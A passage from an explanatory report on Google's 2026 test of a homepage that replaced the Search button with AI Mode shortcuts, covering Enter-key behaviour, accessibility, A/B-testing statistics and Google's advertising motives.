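Google's page is more complicated because, according to most reports of the August test, the I'm Feeling Lucky button was still there. If it is an ordinary submit button in the same form, removing the Search button would make it the first one, and pressing Enter would trigger it and skip the results page. Stein said that Enter worked as usual, and nobody who saw the page reported otherwise, so Google must have avoided this problem.

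One way to avoid this is to hide the Search button but leave it in the code. Ian Hickson, then the editor of the HTML standard, addressed this case in 2012 in *HTMLForms*, a WHATWG mailing-list discussion. He had changed the standard to make clear that a page's styling can't affect which button is the default, so the first submit button is the default even if it's hidden.

The other way is to handle Enter with a script, a small program that runs in the page. Google probably needs one anyway. An ordinary one-line HTML field can't grow to a second line, but Google's box has expanded to fit longer queries since May, as GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026) described. The usual HTML element for several lines of text is a "textarea", where pressing Enter starts a new line. To make Enter submit the text instead, a script has to detect the key press and send the form. Denicola (2019), an editor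 of the HTML standard, suggested the same approach for custom-built fields that browsers don't submit automatically.

If Google does use a script, Google decides what Enter does on its homepage and could change that without changing anything visible. This has mattered more since late November, when, as Schwartz reported, the AI Mode button began switching the box between ordinary search and AI Mode. Enter presumably follows whichever mode is on, though nobody has confirmed this.

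### What Enter opens

Mehta correctly wrote that pressing Enter would bring up "regular Search results, not answers from AI Mode", but regular results can include generated text in AI Overviews. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes these overviews as a core feature of Search that users cannot turn off.

Some searches are much more likely than others to produce an AI Overview. Google said in a March 2025 explainer that these overviews were particularly helpful for complex questions that might previously have taken several searches. Someone who types a bank's name to find its website is therefore less likely to see one than someone who asks how to challenge a bank charge.

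According to Mehta, clicking a suggestion under the search box opens ordinary results, just as pressing Enter does. But if the suggestion turns a three-word search into a full question, the results page is probably more likely to start with an AI Overview. A Google representative told TechRadar (*This new search box does not mean that you'll only get AI*, 2026) that the updated suggestions help people write long questions, "where an AI response is likely the most helpful", but did not say how often these questions lead to an AI Overview.

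### Is there still a Search button in the list of suggestions?

A Search button may still appear once someone starts typing, but the published reports don't confirm it. For years, the list that opened under Google's search box as someone typed had its own Google Search and I'm Feeling Lucky buttons at the bottom. The list covered the original buttons, so a person who typed first and then looked for a button would have used one of these copies.

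The reports from August and November describe the page before anyone types. Android Authority's August article mentions only Enter as a way to run an ordinary search, and Mehta's November article adds clicking a suggestion. Neither article mentions or rules out a button in the list. In January, Google tested a "Send" button that appeared once someone had started typing, so the company had considered other places for such a button.

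If the copy of the button is still there, people who search with a mouse have lost a button they could use only before the list opened. If the copy is gone, they have to find a suggestion that matches their question or learn to press Enter.

Brinkmann (2026) worried about people who don't know that Enter works, and predicted in *Google tests removing the Search button* that some of them would click AI Mode instead, since the shortcuts don't start an ordinary search either. The prediction is plausible, because the AI Mode button is in the box where they have just typed. But Brinkmann gave no figure for how many people search without pressing Enter, and Google has not published one.

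### People who rely on a visible button

A visible button is especially useful to some people with disabilities, such as those who use voice control software. They can operate a web page by speaking the names of the controls they see, so "click Google Search" works without knowing any keyboard shortcuts. Most such software can also press Enter on command, but the user has to know that Enter will submit the search, and the page doesn't indicate this.

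Switch devices let people who can't use a keyboard or mouse control a computer with one or two large buttons, or by blowing into a tube. Software typically highlights the items on the screen in turn, and the user presses the switch when it reaches the one they want. Losing the Search button may make little difference to someone who types this way on an on-screen keyboard, because the keyboard usually has an Enter key. It could matter more to someone who dictates or pastes the query and then has to open the keyboard just to send it.

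The usual reference for such questions is the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). According to HTMHell's *Submit to the Quirks of HTML* (2024), WCAG recommends a submit button in every form. The button is a suggested technique for meeting WCAG's required criteria, not a requirement itself. The related criterion prohibits unexpected changes to the page when someone enters something in a field. A search box that waits for Enter meets this criterion, so the missing button would not by itself make Google's homepage fail.

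Keeping a hidden button in the page's code would help only some of these users. The most common way of hiding it keeps Enter working but also hides the button from voice control and from screen readers, which read pages aloud. Other methods keep the button off the screen but available to screen readers, though voice control users would still have to guess its name. None of the reports describes anyone trying the new homepage with these tools, so its practical effect on their users is unknown.

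Keyboard users have a different problem on Chrome's new tab page, where Google's instructions give Tab and then Enter as the shortcut for opening AI Mode. Many people who navigate by keyboard press Tab to move from a text box to what they expect is a submit button, then press Enter. On that page, they would open AI Mode instead of submitting their search.

### One question about a lease, asked three ways

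Suppose a tenant wants to move out four months early, and the lease sets a fee of two months' rent for doing so. The tenant opens the new homepage and types "Can my landlord charge me for leaving early?"

Pressing Enter sends those words to ordinary search. The results page might list a government housing site, a tenants' organisation and some law firms. An AI Overview could well appear above these results because the question is complex. The tenant has to choose which pages to read and check that they apply to the right country or state. Google does not have the lease, so nothing on the page can take the clause into account.

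Clicking AI Mode sends the same words through fan-out. The model might search for legal limits on early termination fees, for whether a landlord has to look for a new tenant, and for ways to end a lease without a penalty. The tenant gets one generated answer that covers all three, with links. The search about the landlord's duty may be the most valuable, because a tenant who doesn't know that some places have such a rule wouldn't think to look for it. The tenant can then add where the property is and how much notice they can give, without starting again. But the answer could mix rules from different places, which would be harder to notice than in a list of separate sites.

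With Ask about files, the tenant uploads the lease as a PDF and asks what it would cost to leave in March. AI Mode can then find the clause, the notice period and any exceptions. This is the only one of the three routes that uses the tenant's contract. However, a lease can include a charge that local law doesn't allow, and the tenant wouldn't learn that from the document alone. Google doesn't explain on its help page whether AI Mode also searches the web when someone asks about a file. The tenant should ask separately whether the clause is legal, open the links, and compare the answer with the wording of the lease.

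Uploading a lease also gives Google the tenant's name and address, and perhaps the landlord's bank details. Google says on its help page that it uses people's interactions with its AI features to improve them, and that human reviewers help with this. It disconnects what reviewers see from users' accounts and uses automated tools to remove identifying information. Google doesn't mention uploaded files in this passage, so it would be sensible to first cover up personal details, which aren't needed to answer the question about the charge.

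### Getting links without generated text

Google does not offer a setting that removes generated answers from Search altogether. TechRadar's writer asked the company in May whether people could opt out of AI in the new search box, and concluded from the reply that they could not. Two settings look as if they might help, but neither removes AI Overviews from ordinary results:

- **"AI in Search" in Labs.** Turning this off ends a user's participation in Google's experiments. AI Overviews are a released feature, so they stay.
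- **"Always show AI Mode" in Chrome.** Right-clicking the address bar and unselecting this option hides the AI Mode button there. It does not change the results page.

The Web filter does remove AI Overviews. After running a search, the user selects "Web" from the row of filters at the top of the results page, where it is sometimes under "More". The page then shows only text links, so it also leaves out features that some people may want, such as panels of facts about a person or place. For the tenant, the filter would bring back the housing site and the law firms without a summary above them.

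The Web filter is probably still available. Google's help page still listed it in June 2026, and none of the reports on the new homepage mentions its removal. It is less convenient than a homepage button would be, because users have to select it after searching, when an overview may already have appeared.

People can avoid that extra step by setting up a custom search engine in their browser. When someone selects the Web filter, Google adds "udm=14" to the address of the results page. Since Google introduced the filter in 2024, people have used this code to make searches from the address bar open with the filter already on, which bypasses the homepage. Google's help page doesn't mention the method, so the company could break it without notice. It should keep working as long as the filter uses the same code, but the reports on the 2026 homepage don't include a test of it.

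## How does Google test such a change, and what can a small test show?

Google tests a change like this by showing it to a small, randomly chosen share of users and comparing them with people who still have the old page. The test can show quite precisely how many people click the AI shortcuts. It is much worse at showing whether the shortcuts helped them, or whether a few people got stuck without the Search button.

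### How an A/B test works

An A/B test randomly assigns some visitors to the new page and others to a control group that keeps the old one. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything else, including how often people search and how much they like AI. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the new page is the likely cause. Comparing August with July would be less reliable, since people search for different things in different months.

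In *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (2010), Diane Tang and her Google colleagues Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer described how the company runs many of these tests at once. They called experimentation "practically a mantra" at Google and said the company evaluated almost every change that might affect users.

Random assignment usually relies on a cookie, a small identifier that a website stores in the browser. Google can convert the identifier into a number from 0 to 999 and show the new page to browsers numbered 0 to 9, which is 1 percent of them. The number stays the same as long as the browser keeps its cookie, so the page doesn't switch between versions from one visit to the next. For signed-in users, Google can use the account's identifier instead, so they see the same version on all their devices.

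Google runs many tests on the same visitors by sorting the tests into layers and reshuffling the numbers that assign visitors to tests in each layer. Being in a test of the homepage's buttons therefore doesn't change someone's chance of being in a test of how Google ranks pages. Tests that could interfere with each other go in the same layer, where each visitor can be in only one test.

A cookie identifies a browser, not a person, so someone who uses Chrome at home and Edge at work counts as two visitors. Someone who opens a new private window counts as a new visitor each time, because the window starts without cookies.

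Before the test starts, the team should choose the measure that will decide it, because a team that tracks many measures will usually see at least one move by luck. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* says the company looks at "a very long list of metrics", including what people click, how many searches they make, whether they abandon them and how long they take to click a result. By the usual statistical standard, a measure that the change didn't affect still has a 5 percent chance of appearing to move. With 20 unrelated measures of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent.

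One remedy is to judge the test by a single figure, known as an "overall evaluation criterion". *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) defines the term and is based on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts also agreed that test results are only one of several things companies consider before a launch. Google's apparent decision to keep the new layout therefore doesn't prove that the layout performed better in the test.

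### How many tests Google runs

Google's latest public figures are for 2023, when it ran 16,871 live experiments, which real users see, and made 4,781 launches. In 2019, it ran more than 17,000 live experiments and made about 3,600 launches, according to *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020). Launches rose by about a third over those four years, while the number of live experiments barely changed.

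The number of launches in 2023 was 28 percent of the number of live tests, but that is not the chance that a tested change gets released, because one change can go through several live tests and some launches may not have needed any. The Next Web wrote that most of what Google tries never reaches a general release. That is probably right, but these figures can't confirm it.

Google runs hundreds of tests at the same time. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google’s secret search systems* described a list, obtained by outside researchers, of nearly 1,200 Google experiments, more than 800 of them active in June 2025. If Google was still running about 17,000 a year, 800 at a time would mean that each lasted about 17 days on average. The estimate is rough because the list may be incomplete or may include experiments that Google doesn't count in its total. But it is close to the industry norm, since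 Sigerson and colleagues cite a study of 13 organisations which found that most experiments in the industry ran for two weeks or less. If the August test was typical, it ended long before the November release.

Google says a live test usually starts with 0.1 percent of people. In 2016, Search Engine Roundtable quoted Google's search advocate John Mueller referring to "1% launches". Either figure would fit what Stein called "a small test".

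### How many visits a test needs

Even 0.1 percent of Google's visitors is a lot of people, but it takes a lot of people to detect a small effect. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard rule. For something that either happens or doesn't happen on each visit, it comes to:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / δ²

n is the number of visits needed in each group, and p is the share of visits in which the measured event happens on the old page. δ (delta) is the smallest change in that share the test should be able to detect. Both p and δ are fractions, so 2 percent is 0.02. The number 16 comes from two conventional choices, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if the change does nothing and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of size δ.

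Google has not published the homepage figures that the formula needs, so these examples use invented ones. Suppose 2 percent of visits to the old page use AI Mode, and Google wants to detect a rise to 2.1 percent. Then p is 0.02 and δ is 0.001, and each group needs 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.001², or about 314,000 visits.

Now suppose 90 percent of visits end in a search, and Google wants to detect a fall to 89.9 percent. The change is again a tenth of a percentage point, but each group needs 16 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.001², or 1.44 million visits. That is more than four times as many, because random variation is greater when 90 percent of visits have the same outcome than when 98 percent do, which makes a small change harder to detect.

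A fall that small could still matter. It would happen if one visit in 100 came from someone who relied on the Search button, and one in ten of those visits ended without a search. With only 314,000 visits per group, enough for the AI Mode question, the test would miss this fall about three times in four. Google would then see more use of AI Mode but would not detect the lost searches.

The time needed depends on the homepage's traffic. If 50 million visits a day were eligible, a 1 percent test would collect enough visits to answer the AI Mode question in less than a day and the search question in about three days. A test on 0.1 percent, Google's usual starting size, would need about six days for the AI Mode question and 29 for the search question. If it ran for two weeks, it would be very likely to detect the gain in AI Mode but would have only about an even chance of detecting the loss in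 search.

These numbers are minimums, because the rule treats every visit as independent. Someone who opens Google ten times a day and always presses Enter gives Google less information than ten different people would. In a worked example, Zhou and colleagues assumed an average of 4.2 visits per person. The simple rule gave 1,440 visits per group, but the test needed 3,986. When they applied their corrected method to real data, one test that had seemed to need one week turned out to need four weeks.

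### What the August sightings imply

Search Engine Watch found the August layout in Chrome, Edge and Comet, presumably on one machine. If Google had included 1 percent of browsers in the test and chosen each one independently, the chance of all three getting the layout would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

That slightly overstates the coincidence. Search Engine Watch had a story only because one browser already showed the layout, so only the other two need explaining. At 1 percent, the chance that both would match is still only one in 10,000. The table gives the chances for other shares, along with the chance that someone else would try three browsers and find nothing.

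| Share of browsers in the test | All three have the layout | The other two have it, if the first does | Three browsers elsewhere all lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 99.7% |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 97% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 73% |
| 50% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 | 12.5% |

If the test covered a larger share of browsers, the three matching browsers would be less surprising. The AI Mode button that Search Engine Roundtable found in several browsers in July 2025 turned out to be a release. But a test on half of all browsers would be large, and Android Authority's writer could not find the August layout in any browser. If the writer tried three, a 50 percent test would produce that result only one time in eight.

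The writer's VPN doesn't add much. In a test that assigns browsers by cookie, changing the apparent country doesn't reassign the browser, so only switching browsers counts as another try.

More likely, something linked Search Engine Watch's three browsers. Browsers on one machine normally share an internet address, which also gives a rough location. If Google had chosen whole networks or areas, all three would have shown the same version of the homepage. Google could also have limited the test to a few places and included half the browsers there, which would still be a small test worldwide. tbreak listed location among the possible limits at the time. Alternatively, the tester may have copied Chrome's data, including Google's cookie, into the other browsers.

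The AI Mode button that Schwartz reported missing in November was absent from only one of the user's sessions, which looks more like assignment by cookie. But that was a different test, and Google doesn't have to assign every test the same way.

The shortcuts' disappearance on signing in is also a clue to whom Google was targeting. If Google had randomly chosen 1 percent of browsers and, separately, 1 percent of accounts, 99 out of 100 people with the shortcuts would have lost them on signing in, even if Google wasn't targeting signed-out visitors. So in a test that small, the disappearance would be almost no evidence of targeting. But the three matching browsers suggest that Google chose a large share, at least in some places. With a large share, more people would have kept the shortcuts by chance when they signed in, so losing them is slightly better evidence that Google had left signed-in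 users out.

The best explanation is that the test was small overall but covered a large share of signed-out visitors in certain places or on certain networks. That would explain why the tester's browsers matched, why signing in made a difference, and why Android Authority couldn't find the page. But this is a guess based on one tester's machine and one writer's failed attempts.

The number of people named in Search Engine Roundtable's post isn't enough to work out what share of users were in the test, because most people who look and see the usual page don't report it. People who write about search look at Google's pages all the time, and if 300 of them had checked that day, a 1 percent test would have produced about three sightings.

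### How results change after the first few days

People often try a new button because it is new. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) defines this "novelty effect" as a desire to use new technology that tends to fade. With a "primacy effect", use instead grows as people learn what something is for. A company that stops the test too early can make the wrong decision because of either effect.

Both effects could have been at work on the August page. Curiosity would make the shortcuts look more popular in the first week than they would be later. Removing the Search button might look worse at first than it was, because someone who had always clicked it could be stuck on the first visit, learn to press Enter on the second and have no trouble afterwards.

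Schwartz doubted that the shortcuts would hold people's attention even at first. After 20 years of ignoring the I'm Feeling Lucky button, Schwartz wrote, "I might be conditioned to ignore these new additional buttons." A professional search reporter is not a typical visitor, but many other people have also ignored that row of buttons for years.

Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data to avoid them. When Pinterest tested badges, its daily users rose by 7 percent soon after the start, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 percent, which still made the change worthwhile.

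Short-test results rarely reverse completely over time. Researchers at Netflix reviewed 200 tests and found that in 95 percent of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. So if the shortcuts clearly increased the use of AI Mode in a two-week test, they probably still increased it two months later, though perhaps by less. But the workshop warned that short tests can be a poor guide to radical changes, and removing the homepage's main button may be one.

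Google would also have had trouble following signed-out visitors for long. If someone clears their cookies, Google counts them as a new visitor and may assign them to the other group. The only signed-out visitors it can follow for two months are those who keep their cookies, and they may not behave like everyone else.

### Why more clicks do not prove that a button helps

Some people will click a new button under Google's search box because they are curious, because they misread the label, or because the button they wanted is gone. A click on Brainstorm counts the same whether the person wanted ideas or was looking for Google Search.

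Some of those clicks would also have happened anyway, because people with the old page could already reach all three tools through the plus menu or by opening AI Mode. A fair test would compare how many people in each group made an image by any route. If the shortcuts got a million clicks but use of the plus menu fell by 900,000, only 100,000 clicks would be additional use.

Increased use can be a bad sign. In an experiment cited by Sigerson and colleagues, Bing deliberately gave some users worse results. Those users worked harder at refining their searches to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Counting only searches in the first few days might have made the worse results look like an improvement. On Google's homepage, six follow-up questions in a conversation could mean that the user found AI Mode useful or that its earlier answers didn't help.

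Google says it doesn't launch a change unless it can show that it makes things better for people. But its account of live tests describes measuring whether "engagement with the new feature is positive", which is not the same thing. Better evidence would be that people came back to a tool after the first week, or stopped searching because they had found what they needed. The second is hard to see in the data, since people also stop searching when they give up.

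Google also pays people outside the company to rate search results, and in 2023 it ran 124,942 comparisons in which they judged two sets of results side by side. That method is better suited to testing changes in ranking than to testing a row of buttons. Interviews may be more useful here. Sullivan describes a research team that shows people different versions of a project and asks what they think. Google has not said whether it did this for the new homepage.

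The August page also removed the Search button and added the shortcuts at the same time. If searches fell, Google couldn't tell from that page alone whether people missed the button or had gone to AI Mode instead. To separate the two effects, Google would need to show four groups of users different pages: the old page, the old page with the shortcuts added, the old page without the Search button, and the page with both changes. Marie Haynes's screenshot of a version with extra buttons suggests that Google was comparing more than two designs, but no report describes all four.

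### Testing a feature by taking it away

A company can also measure a feature's value by hiding it from a random group and seeing what those people do instead. Schwartz suggested this as the reason the AI Mode button was missing in November, and the missing Search button in August could have the same explanation. If people without the Search button search just as often and as quickly, it adds little beyond what the Enter key already does.

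What such a test measures depends on which other routes to AI Mode remain. Hiding the AI Mode button on the homepage shows the value of the button, not of AI Mode, because people may still reach AI Mode from the results page. The second removal that Schwartz reported in November comes closer to testing AI Mode itself, because it took away routes on the results page.

An average can also hide the effect on people who depend on a feature. If 99 visitors in 100 never click the Search button, removing it will barely change the overall figures, even if the hundredth can't search without it. Google could look separately at people who used to click the button, but only if it had recorded their earlier visits. It would have no such record for a signed-out visitor who has just cleared their cookies.

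Removal tests are most informative when they run for a long time. Facebook removed several quality rules, including ones against clickbait, from the system that ranked posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4 percent more posts, according to Sigerson and colleagues. A test that ended then would have suggested dropping the rules, but after two years these users were less active than others.

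In the November post quoted by Mehta, Stein didn't say how long Google had tested the sidebar, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the benefit he described lasted once users got used to it.

Google could still run a long test of the new homepage by keeping the old one for a small group after everyone else has moved. Companies call this a holdback. Someone who still has the Search button in December would have no way to tell whether they are in a holdback or waiting for the rollout.

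## Why would Google give the button's place to AI tools?

Google most likely replaced the Search button with AI shortcuts to get more people to use AI Mode, which all three shortcuts open. Google and its critics broadly agree on this goal but give different reasons for it. Google says people will find the tools useful, while commentators point to competition from chatbots and Google's interest in changing how people search. Quick advertising income is the least likely motive, because AI Mode searches currently earn Google less than ordinary ones.

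### Google's own reasons

In August, Robby Stein said the shortcuts would help people discover what Search can do. Schwartz guessed the same, since the tools were otherwise hidden in the plus menu. This is a plausible reason for adding the shortcuts, but it doesn't explain why they replaced the Search button. Google could have put them beside it, and at least one version of the August page had more buttons in that row.

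Stein also said that most people press Enter. If so, removing the Search button does little harm. Removing the little-used I'm Feeling Lucky button would probably do no more harm, yet most reporters still saw it on the new page. Google may have kept it because nothing else on the page does what it was built to do, while the Search button only duplicates the Enter key, but Google has not said this.

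Google's third reason is that people's questions are changing. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, told NPR in May that people were using more natural language and "asking the question that they really have", as GBH reported. In November, Stein said more of these questions had follow-ups. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said on the third-quarter earnings call on 28 October that AI Mode queries were on average three times as long as traditional searches, and that about one in five involved voice, images or documents (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*).

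Pichai's figures are weaker evidence of a change in search habits than they seem. They compare two kinds of search at one time, not the same people's searches over several years. People with long questions have more reason to choose AI Mode than people looking for a bank's website, so AI Mode queries would be longer even if nobody's habits had changed. Google has also encouraged longer questions with the search box it redesigned in May. The one-in-five figure combines voice, images and documents, so it doesn't show how many people want to ask about a file.

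### The latest figures on use

Most of the figures below come from Abu-Fadel's report on the third-quarter results and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The number of daily AI Mode users comes from Search Engine Journal's report on the same quarter of 2025.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI Mode each month | Over 1 billion | May 2026 |
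| People using AI Mode each day | Over 75 million | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Users of the separate Gemini app | 1 billion, period not stated | October 2026 |
| Average length of an AI Mode query | Three times a traditional search | October 2026 |
| Growth in all Google searches | Fastest in five years, rate not stated | October 2026 |
| Revenue from "Google Search and other" | $63.35 billion, up 12% in a year | July to September 2026 |

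Comparing the two counts of AI Mode users doesn't measure growth, because one is monthly and the other is daily. A monthly count includes anyone who clicked the button once out of curiosity, while a daily count mostly reflects people who use AI Mode often. The daily figure is also more than a year old, from when AI Mode was still new in most countries.

### Competition from ChatGPT

Tom's Guide wrote that Google Search was starting to look like ChatGPT, and that the new homepage put Google into more direct competition with it. The comparison is fair, because people already ask chatbots to make pictures, read documents and suggest ideas. Google's staff had already tested a homepage design in January 2023 as one of several possible responses to ChatGPT. But Tom's Guide gave no figures for how many people use ChatGPT or how many searches Google has lost to it.

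Pichai said searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that most AI Mode queries were "incremental", meaning they added to total searches instead of replacing other searches. Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026) quotes Schindler's remark from The Register's report on the call.

These figures don't rule out a threat from ChatGPT, because chatbots could be growing faster still. Some of Google's growth may also come from how it counts queries. If it counts each follow-up as a separate query, a conversation with five questions adds five to the total, even if the person would once have run a single search and read two of the results.

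Competition explains why Google is investing in AI search better than it explains these shortcuts. Google could have linked from the homepage to its Gemini app, a chatbot with a billion users. The shortcuts open AI Mode instead, so Google seems to want people to chat with AI within Search.

### Making AI Mode a habit

Tom's Guide also argued that Google was "experimenting with making AI the starting point" and teaching people a new way to search. TechSpot was harsher, suggesting that Google might be testing its users' tolerance so it could build a bigger business out of Gemini and earn back its investment in AI.

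Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on infrastructure in the third quarter, about two thirds of it on servers and networking equipment, according to the Register report. Only part of that money is for Search, since Google also rents computing power to other companies through Google Cloud, whose revenue doubled in a year.

The best evidence for the habit explanation is the sidebar Google added in November. It lists a person's earlier AI searches, so it is useful only to people who come back. Google's chief executive also told investors that people loved AI Mode and AI Overviews and were "coming back to Search more" (Pichai (2026), *Q1 2026 earnings call*). On 22 July, less than three weeks before reporters found the new homepage, he described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience" (Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

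However, Google has been careful not to present AI Mode as a replacement for ordinary search. In September 2025, Logan Kilpatrick of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, posted that AI Mode would become the default. Two days later, he denied saying it was replacing the main search, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026).

Google has also been cautious in designing the homepage. It says most people use the Enter key, so the quickest way to change their habits would be to make that key open AI Mode. Google left Enter alone and removed a button that it says most people don't need. Then, in late November, it turned the AI Mode button into a switch that also leads back to ordinary search. Google seems to want AI Mode to become a habit, but so far it has encouraged people to use it without forcing them to.

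### The conjecture about signed-out visitors

The Next Web offers a more specific explanation, speculating that Google chose signed-out visitors for the August test because they are the most likely to be "trying something else". Google has not confirmed this.

The main evidence about whom Google wanted to reach is that the shortcuts disappeared when Search Engine Watch's tester signed in, though that may only have been a change of test group. The Next Web also pointed out that the layout had appeared in Comet, a competitor's browser, but this is weak evidence because the tester chose to try Comet.

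The Next Web gave no evidence that signed-out visitors use other companies' AI tools more than anyone else. Some may be loyal Google users in a private window or on a library computer, and others may never have needed a Google account.

The conjecture doesn't fit well with what a CNET reporter saw in November, when the new page appeared only while the reporter was signed in. Even if Google had widened the audience by then, the shortcuts should still have appeared when the reporter was signed out. The conjecture might explain whom Google tested first, but it doesn't explain why Google wanted the shortcuts on the page.

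### How ads work in AI Mode

Google has shown ads in AI Mode since May 2025, according to *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026). Ads labeled "Sponsored" can appear inside or beside the generated answer when a question or conversation has "commercial relevance".

In Google's example, someone asks how to build a website for a small business with limited resources. AI Mode answers with a step-by-step guide. Google may then add an ad for a website builder, because choosing one could be the person's next step.

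Advertisers can list the exact words that should trigger a traditional search ad. That works less well for long questions, which few advertisers would think to list. For AI Overviews, Google therefore matches ads to the generated text as well as the question, according to its *About ads and AI Overviews*. To appear there, advertisers have to use "broad match", which lets Google show an ad for related searches, or a type of campaign that doesn't need keywords. The same kinds of campaign are eligible for AI Mode.

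On 28 October 2026, Google announced ads under follow-up answers in the United States. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, described a conversation on 6 November in which rows of sponsored phones and phone cases appeared under two of the answers. American advertisers can't opt out, and Google doesn't tell them which answer their ad appeared under. A single response can contain up to four ads, though Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode With Four Ads*, was not sure that this was new.

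Reid argues that these ads can be more suitable because Google can tell from a conversation when someone has moved from researching to buying. Carolina Milanesi, an independent technology analyst interviewed by NPR, worried that people would have fewer choices and find it harder to tell whether a shop had paid to be recommended. The "Sponsored" label should help with the second problem if people notice it.

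Google says that people click sponsored items in AI Mode's product lists about as often as unpaid ones. Schwartz asked whether the same was true of text links, and Abu-Fadel noted that TechCrunch's report on the call gave no figures to support Google's claim. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that AI Mode earns as much as ordinary search, because revenue also depends on how often ads appear and how much advertisers pay for each click.

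### Why Google has reason to be cautious

Google's search business is still growing, but more slowly. Revenue from "Google Search and other" rose by 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third, compared with the same quarters of 2025. It hardly changed from the second quarter ($63.27 billion; Southern, 2026, *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration*) to the third ($63.35 billion), whereas the growth rates imply a rise of 4 or 5 percent between the same two quarters of 2025.

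Schindler linked the slowdown to "lower monetization" in AI Mode, meaning its searches bring in less money. The Register presented this as the cause, but *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) described it as one of the reasons Google gave. On 29 October, the day after the results, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent, their worst day since the company went public in 2004.

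*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that people clicked 8 percent more ads in the third quarter than a year earlier, and that the average price of a click rose by 4 percent. Together these account for the 12 percent rise in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). Over the first nine months of the year, clicks rose by 11 percent and the price by the same 4 percent, so the slowdown came from clicks. The click count also includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store, so it does not measure Search alone.

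If searches grew by more than 8 percent, Google was getting fewer ad clicks per search than a year before. That would fit Schindler's explanation, but Google hasn't published how much searches grew.

Schindler argued that AI Mode would pay off in time, because most of its queries are additional and many come from people starting to decide what to buy. But AI Mode can reduce Google's income even if most of its queries are additional. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary search earns 3 cents, an AI Mode search earns 1 cent, and 40 of every 100 AI Mode searches replace ordinary ones. Google earns 100 cents from the 100 AI Mode searches but loses the 120 cents that the 40 ordinary searches would have earned. At these rates, AI Mode adds to Google's income, before computing costs, only if fewer than a third of its searches replace ordinary ones.

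The gap in earnings may also shrink as Google brings ads in AI Mode to more countries. Throughout the third quarter, AI Mode had ads only in the United States. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google was extending them to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia. Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were due to follow by the end of the year.

In *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, Landymore (2026) cited a New York Times report that search advertising had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. Its share was 49.7 percent, but it fell below half because Google Cloud's revenue rose by about $15.6 billion in a year. Without that increase, Search's share would have been about 57 percent, so the drop isn't evidence that AI is damaging Search.

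The same article has a better warning sign. Marshall Evans, who places search ads for small businesses, had cut one client's monthly spending on them from $2,000 to $500 in a year and moved money to streaming services and Reddit. This is only one client, but if many advertisers did the same, Google would lose income even as the number of searches kept rising.

Quick advertising income is therefore an unlikely motive for the new homepage. The three shortcuts are poor places to sell ads, since someone who wants a picture for a birthday card or help with a lease is often not shopping. That also makes them fairly safe for Google to promote. They mostly do things a page of links can't, so they should replace fewer of the searches that earn money than a button sending every question to AI Mode would. Google may have chosen them partly for this reason, though it has never said so.

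### Can the sign-in wall reveal a motive?

The sign-in requirement for Create images shows how hard it is to infer a company's motives from a design. Google hasn't explained the requirement. The Next Web guessed that the reason was cost, but it could also be the age limit on some image generation, or Google may have wanted more people to sign in. The Next Web noted that Google had been pushing account verification harder, with a selfie video check for people recovering an account. But that check applies to people who already have accounts, so it is weak evidence that Google was trying to get new people to sign up.

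Each of these reasons would lead Google to require people to sign in, so the requirement alone can't show which is right, but other details of the design might. If cost were the only reason, Google could let signed-out visitors make one or two pictures before asking them to sign in, although people could get around that limit by clearing their cookies. If age were the reason, Google should still refuse someone signed in to a 15-year-old's account. No report describes anyone trying this.

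If Google mainly wanted people to sign in, the shortcut should have stayed on the page afterwards so they could continue. It disappeared on Search Engine Watch's machine, which counts against this motive, though a change of test group could again explain this. Cost remains a reasonable guess, but age fits the known facts about as well, and Google could have had both in mind.

Such guesses can quickly turn into news, as happened when the AI Mode button went missing for one user on 30 October. The timing looked significant because Google had told investors two days earlier that AI Mode searches earned less. Rijo traced the coverage. Schwartz reported the removal with some doubt, but Search Engine Roundtable's daily summary left the doubt out. The news site NewsBytes then described the test as a study of how much people use or miss the button, without naming a source, and an Android Authority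 headline linked the test to the fall in Alphabet's shares.

Google did not comment in any of these reports. In the same week, it was adding ads to AI Mode in ten more countries, which suggests it was not about to abandon the feature.

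## Does the new layout steer people away from websites, and with what effect?

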